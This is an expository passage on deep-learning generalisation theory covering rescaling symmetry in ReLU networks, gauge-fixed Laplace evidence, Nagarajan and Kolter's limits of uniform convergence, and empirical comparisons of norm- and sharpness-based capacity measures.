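In *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, Pal and Rai (2026) work out the consequences for the one-unit network. If the sum of the squared inputs equals the noise variance, the best value of $\lambda$ is about 0.076 at (2, 3) and 0.0025 at (20, 0.3). Equivalent networks therefore get different priors, which lead to different estimates of how uncertain their predictions are.

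Pal and Rai solve this by computing the evidence after gauge fixing. A parameter $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 (not a margin here) determines the point on the orbit. Every hidden unit has an incoming norm of 1 when $\gamma = 0$ and an outgoing norm of 1 when $\gamma = 1$. The two norms are equal when $\gamma = 0.5$.

Across 20 random rescalings of one network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the standard method's chosen precision varied by a factor of four, its log evidence by 34,700, and some of its predicted probabilities by up to 0.26. Gauge fixing removed these differences, apart from rounding errors. On a CIFAR-10 convolutional network, it reduced the average mismatch between the network's confidence and its accuracy from 0.25 to 0.13. It didn't improve the predictions of ResNets on CIFAR-100, whose trained weights were already close to balanced.

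Rescaling can reverse a choice between models. With gauge fixing, the evidence favoured a CIFAR-10 network of width 64 over one of width 128. Pal and Rai then applied strong random rescalings to the narrower network and mild ones to the wider network. The standard evidence favoured the wider network in all 400 comparisons, though the rescalings had not changed either network's predictions.

Each value of $\gamma$ gives a different invariant evidence. Pal and Rai choose the $\gamma$ that gives the highest evidence. This $\gamma$ was 0.25 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.5 for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

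### The limits of uniform convergence

Removing the effect of rescaling may not be enough to make capacity bounds work. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed that some well-known bounds get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST with SGD, one example at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As the number of examples $n$ grew, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, but two bounds that use products of layer norms grew at least like $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7 and the bounds grew by a factor of at least about 4.8. This problem was less severe with larger batches.

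Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no norm can help. They considered a linear classifier, a wide ReLU network and an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, all trained by gradient descent or SGD. In each case, they restricted the class to functions that training produces and that have a test error of at most a small $\epsilon$. No norm could narrow the class further without excluding functions that training might select. Even so, the best uniform convergence bound on the gap between training and test error was above roughly $1 - \epsilon$.

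A simplified linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose each input has one useful coordinate, equal to $0.071y$, where $y$ is the label 1 or −1, and a million coordinates of random noise, whose squares add up to about 1. We train on 100 examples by setting the weights to $w = \sum_i y_ix_i$, which points in the direction of the first gradient step from zero. On a new example, the useful coordinate contributes about 0.5 to $y\,(w \cdot x)$ and the noise contributes about ±0.01, so the classifier is almost always right.

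If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the noise contributes about −1 to $y\,(w \cdot x)$, because each example's noise was part of the sum that formed $w$. The total is then about −0.5, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. If the noise is symmetric, the reversed set is just as likely a sample as the original. So for almost any sample, there is a classifier that training could have produced from another sample, with a test error near zero but an error of 100% on this one. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for that classifier too. The classifier has no hidden units, so rescaling does not contribute to the failure.

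One objection is that this failure is harmless, because the classifier does worse on the reversed sample than on new data, and a guarantee only needs to rule out doing worse on new data than on the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter respond that nearly all existing uniform convergence bounds are two-sided. They also prove that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one direction only, become nearly vacuous in their examples.

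Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in 2020 that uniform convergence can still be useful indirectly, if we apply it to a simpler classifier that behaves almost the same as the trained one on new data. In the linear example, we could set all the noise weights to zero. The resulting classifier uses only the useful coordinate, so it belongs to a very small class, and its test error is also near zero.

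Nagarajan and Kolter's examples do not contradict the classical result that, for classification, uniform convergence is necessary for learning. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the classical result concerns problems that can be learned whatever the distribution of the data, whereas the examples concern one algorithm on one distribution.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that uniform convergence might still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. They set this case aside because the puzzle is why networks generalise without it, but many networks in practical use are trained with weight decay. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats the caveat about regularisation.

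According to Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues, Gastpar and co-authors proved in 2025 that an algorithm has a tight bound exactly when the training sample leaves little uncertainty about the algorithm's test loss.

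## Do capacity measures predict which networks generalise?

Some capacity measures rank similarly trained networks quite well, but none tested so far works across all architectures and training settings. The path norm has usually ranked networks better than products of layer norms have. Rescaling invariance does not guarantee a better ranking, though, because the plain weight norm sometimes does better than either, even though rescaling can make it as large as we like.

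Ranking networks by how well they generalise is easier than bounding their errors. Bounds of 300% for one network and 600% for another guarantee nothing about either, but the network with the lower bound may still generalise better.

A quantity that is useful as a training penalty isn't necessarily a useful measure of the trained network. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of weight decay, which often improves test performance even though rescaling changes the sum of squared weights. This does little harm during training, because minimising the penalty balances the units, but a network measured later may be far from balanced. A quantity may also be a useful measure even if penalising it doesn't help. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) points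 out that the penalty may make training harder, or that the optimiser may already have been keeping the quantity small.

### Counting weights

In the 2017 chapter's width experiment, counting weights ranks the networks in the wrong order beyond 32 hidden units. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks of different widths on MNIST images shrunk to 100 pixels, so a network with $H$ hidden units had $110H$ weights. Training error reached zero at 32 units, or 3,520 weights, but test error kept falling as they added more units. From 455 units onwards, the weights outnumbered the 50,000 training images.

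Conjugate gradient, which used the whole training set at every step, gave almost the same results as SGD, so the random choice of batches can't be what kept the wide networks from overfitting.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported that standard networks still reached zero training error when random labels replaced the true ones, and that training took only a small constant factor longer. Their test error was no better than chance. A measure that depends only on the architecture has the same value whether a network is trained on true or random labels, so it can't explain why the network generalises only with true labels.

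### Norms and sharpness on random labels

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues used random labels to test capacity measures that depend on the trained weights (*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2017). They trained convolutional VGG networks to zero training error on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels.

They divided each norm by the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the others. Otherwise, the norm would mostly reflect how long the network had trained, because the weights keep growing under the cross-entropy loss even after the network classifies every example correctly. They set the margin to the value that 5% of the training images fell below, so that a few unusual images wouldn't determine it.

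One experiment compared four capacity measures on networks trained with true labels and with random ones. The measures were the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ path norms, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, and the product of their spectral norms. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a layer's matrix can stretch a vector. All four measures were higher for random labels, and the difference grew with the number of training examples. A capacity measure should behave this way, since each random label is something extra for the network to memorise.

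Sharpness alone was less reliable, and in some cases the networks trained on random labels were less sharp. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore argued for using sharpness and a norm together. Their reason comes from a PAC-Bayes bound. If we add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight and centre the prior at zero, the expected test loss exceeds the training loss by at most

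$$\text{expected sharpness} + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\Big)},$$

where the expected sharpness is the average rise in training loss that the noise causes. More noise raises this term but lowers the norm term. Instead of choosing one noise level, they plotted the two terms against each other for many levels. The curves for true labels were much lower than those for random labels.

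Combining expected sharpness with a norm term doesn't remove the effect of rescaling. On the curve $uv = 1$, the expected sharpness is about $\sigma^2(u^2+v^2)/2$ and the norm term contains $(u^2+v^2)/(2\sigma^2)$. Moving $(u, v)$ from $(1, 1)$ to $(10, 0.1)$ makes both about 50 times larger. In the experiments, the noise on each weight was partly proportional to the weight's size, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

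Another experiment compared networks that all fitted the same 10,000 correctly labelled images. To make some of them generalise badly, the researchers added varying numbers of randomly labelled images to the training set. Test error rose with the number of added images, and so did the norms. Sharpness again predicted generalisation poorly by itself and better when combined with a norm.

The measures could be used to detect memorised random labels, but they couldn't explain the width experiment that had prompted the search for them. When the researchers repeated that experiment on MNIST, test error fell as the networks grew, but the norms all fell only up to 128 hidden units. Beyond that, the Frobenius product and the $\ell_1$ path norm rose. The $\ell_2$ path norm kept falling, but the capacity bound that uses it also includes the number of hidden units, and with this factor the bound no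 longer agreed with test error. The combination of sharpness and norm also failed beyond 128 units.

### The large comparisons of 2019 and 2020

Jiang and colleagues considered random labels an artificial test, because people don't normally train on them. They instead varied seven ordinary choices: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Three options for each gave 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Including repeats and a further set on SVHN, they tested over 40 measures on more than 10,000 networks. They trained the networks to about the same cross-entropy loss, since otherwise the training loss could predict the generalisation gap.

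They computed Kendall's rank correlation between each measure and the gap in error rates. A correlation over all the networks can be misleading. Depth had a strong effect on the gap, so a measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362. They therefore also calculated the correlation among networks that differed in just one of the seven choices, and averaged the results. The same measure gets only 0.11 on this controlled score.

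| Measure | Correlation over all networks | Controlled score | Can rescaling one unit change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | no |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | yes |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | no |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 | no |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.297 | 0.117 | yes |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.559 | −0.482 | yes |

The path norm did best of these. In the main results, it correlated positively with the gap for each of the seven choices, although a fuller table in the appendix lists the correlation for dropout as −0.190 instead of 0.270. The Fisher–Rao norm is also rescaling-invariant but did much worse, so invariance alone doesn't explain the path norm's success.

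Depth explains most of the failure of the Frobenius product. Deeper networks generalised better in this collection, but multiplying more layer norms usually gives a larger product, and the correlation for depth was −0.909. A related measure, which Jiang and colleagues call the sum of Frobenius norms, had the same correlations as the product for the other six choices but 0.913 for depth, and its overall correlation was 0.418. The spectral product failed more broadly, with a negative correlation for all seven choices. Dropout may be part of the reason, because it usually narrows the generalisation gap but was associated with larger norms in these networks.

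Adding the weight norm to a measure based on worst-case sharpness did not improve its controlled score, which was 0.398 with the norm and 0.406 without it. The best measure overall, with a controlled score of 0.516, was a version of sharpness that scaled each weight's perturbation by that weight's size.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to the averaging in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They argued that a measure meant to explain generalisation should work in every setting under study, and that a good average can hide complete failures. They tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each test compared two settings that differed in one respect, such as depths of 2 and 3, with ten random seeds per setting. They then looked for the comparison in which each measure did worst.

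Every measure predicted the wrong direction for every seed in at least one comparison. On average, the path norm again did well and the spectral product poorly. The worst cases also included a problem that was not visible in the averages. Some measures based on Frobenius norms grew with the size of the training set, mostly in shallow, narrow networks, although more data normally reduces the generalisation gap.

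Rejecting a measure for a single failure among thousands of comparisons is harsh, since the measure can still be useful. Many comparisons were also too noisy to count. The networks were all so large that width hardly mattered, and only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between widths showed a difference in generalisation larger than the noise.

### Two measures without a formula

The measures that Jiang and colleagues tested combined sharpness and a norm into a single number. Cheng and colleagues asked whether this formula was the problem. Their test compares only pairs of networks in which one is both less sharp and less complex than the other. That network should have the smaller generalisation gap, and the contradiction rate is the share of pairs in which it has the larger one.

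Take four networks:

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.20 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |

A is lower on both measures than B, C and D, and both B and C are lower than D, so the two measures together predict which network has the smaller gap in five pairs. The prediction is wrong only for B and D, where B has the larger gap, so the error rate is 20%. B and C have no prediction because B is less sharp but more complex. Ranking by sharpness alone covers all six pairs and is wrong for two, or 33%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from leaving out the difficult pair, B and C.

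Cheng and colleagues combined four measures of sharpness with four of complexity, which gives sixteen combinations. All the sharpness measures scale the perturbations by the weights, so they are rescaling-invariant. Two use the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after this scaling. The other two replace these with the actual change in loss over a larger distance. For instance, the finite-scale trace is

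$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[L(w + \sigma\,|w| \odot \delta)] - L(w)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\delta$ contains independent standard normal numbers. With $\sigma = 0.5$, as in the main results, a weight typically changes by about half its size. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the formula approaches half the ordinary trace.

The complexity measures are the weight norm, the $\ell_2$ path norm, the product of spectral norms, and a norm of the network's outputs. Cheng and colleagues adjust the path norm and the spectral product for depth by taking a root. They call the spectral product scale-invariant, but it is invariant only when we rescale every unit in a layer by the same factor. In the two-unit example $3\max(0, x_1 + 2x_2) + \max(0, -2x_1 + x_2)$, the product is $\sqrt5 \cdot \sqrt{10} \approx 7.1$. Multiplying only unit 1's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises the product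 to about 23.3 without changing the function.

For each architecture, they used SGD to train about 50 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01. They trained the WideResNets on CIFAR-100 and the others on CIFAR-10. The table shows the contradiction rates for the finite-scale trace combined with each complexity measure.

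| Networks | Output norm | Weight norm | Path norm | Spectral product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 14.0% |
| VGG-13 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-18, no batch normalisation | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| VGG-13, no batch normalisation | 3.4% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| The four CIFAR-10 architectures pooled | 2.1% | 29.9% | 36.8% | 28.2% |
| WideResNet | 1.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
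| WideResNet, no batch normalisation | 31.3% | 40.0% | 41.9% | 38.5% |

Random guessing would give about 50%, so most of these rates are very good. But the differences between the smallest ones mean little, because only 30 ResNet-18 networks passed the filter. They form at most 435 pairs, so a rate of 3.0% corresponds to at most 13 contradictions.

The results depended heavily on the distance over which sharpness was measured. For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, combining the weight norm with the ordinary trace gave a contradiction rate of 49.5%, compared with 3.4% when it was combined with the finite-scale trace. One likely reason is that a confident classifier has almost no curvature at its solution, whatever its test error. Larger perturbations can change its answers and so reveal differences that the curvature doesn't show.

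### Why the weight norm can beat the path norm

For ResNet-18, the weight norm did better than the path norm only when combined with sharpness. When each norm was used alone to rank every pair, the path norm ranked 8.3% of pairs wrongly and the weight norm 14.0%. Adding the finite-scale trace, a measure of sharpness, reduced the weight norm's contradiction rate to 3.0% but left the path norm's almost unchanged. A combination's contradiction rate depends on whether the two measures make different mistakes, so a measure that is worse alone can be better in combination.

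Still, it is surprising that the weight norm predicts anything, since rescaling can change it without changing the function the network computes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that SGD with weight decay keeps the weights balanced, which limits how much the arbitrary choice of scale can affect the norm. This is plausible, since an exactly balanced network has the smallest weight norm that rescaling can reach, but ordinary weight decay doesn't always balance a network within one training run.

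The weight norm may also predict generalisation because it reflects how a network was trained. Weight decay and the learning rate affect both the size of the weights and the generalisation gap, and Cheng and colleagues varied both settings. In a network with batch normalisation, the scale of the weights before each normalisation layer has almost no effect on the output, so it can help predict generalisation only by reflecting how the network was trained. Jiang and colleagues warn about such correlations, in which a training choice changes the measure and the gap separately.

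Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the same point with support vector machines, which are linear classifiers. The classifier's answer is the sign of $w \cdot x$, so multiplying $w$ by 10 changes no answers. But the training method picks the shortest $w$ for which every training example $(x, y)$ satisfies $y\,(w \cdot x) \ge 1$. The norm of this $w$ is one divided by the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example, and a large distance helps generalisation. The norm therefore helps predict how well a classifier generalises when it comes straight from this method, but not after someone rescales it. Similarly, the weight norm could predict well which ordinary trained ReLU networks generalise, but fail once we rescale a few of them.

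Pooling networks from the four CIFAR-10 architectures, a milder version of this test, raised the weight norm's contradiction rate to 29.9%. The architectures have different numbers of weights, and a network with four times as many weights of the same typical size has twice the norm, so the values aren't directly comparable. The path norm's rate was even higher, at 36.8%. It is rescaling-invariant, but that doesn't put different architectures on a common scale.

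### Measuring the outputs instead

The output norm, which Cheng and colleagues call the function norm, was the only complexity measure that still predicted generalisation well after pooling. To compute it, we run the network on a fixed set of reference inputs and subtract each input's average score from its scores, since only the differences between scores affect the predictions. Then we square all the results, add them up and take the square root. With one reference input and scores (5, 1, 0), the average is 2, the centred scores are (3, −1, −2), and the norm is $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.7$.

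Unlike the path norm, the output norm is the same for any two weight settings that compute the same function, so it can be used without first listing the symmetries. However, it depends on the choice of reference inputs and does not reflect differences that appear only on other inputs.

The output norm's success may partly reflect how Cheng and colleagues defined the generalisation gap. They used the difference in loss, whereas Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues used the difference in error rates. Suppose we double all the scores of a classifier that fits its training data. Its answers stay the same, but its mistakes become more confident. With two labels, a test image whose wrong score is ahead by 5 has a loss of about 5, which rises to about 10 after doubling. The training loss stays near zero, so the gap in loss nearly doubles, and the output norm doubles too. The norm would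 therefore correctly predict the larger gap even though the error rate hadn't changed. The same scaling problem led Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues to divide by the margin. Requiring a training loss of at most 0.01 doesn't prevent it, because networks' training losses can still differ below that limit.

The output norm also performed poorly for the WideResNets without batch normalisation. Alone, it ranked 29.1% of pairs wrongly, and the finite-scale trace didn't improve on this. The sixteen combinations had contradiction rates from 27.7% to 61.8%. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, because 47 of the 48 networks passed the filter, and the same measures worked well for WideResNets with batch normalisation. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measures of sharpness and complexity would solve the problem or whether generalisation in these networks depends on something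 else.
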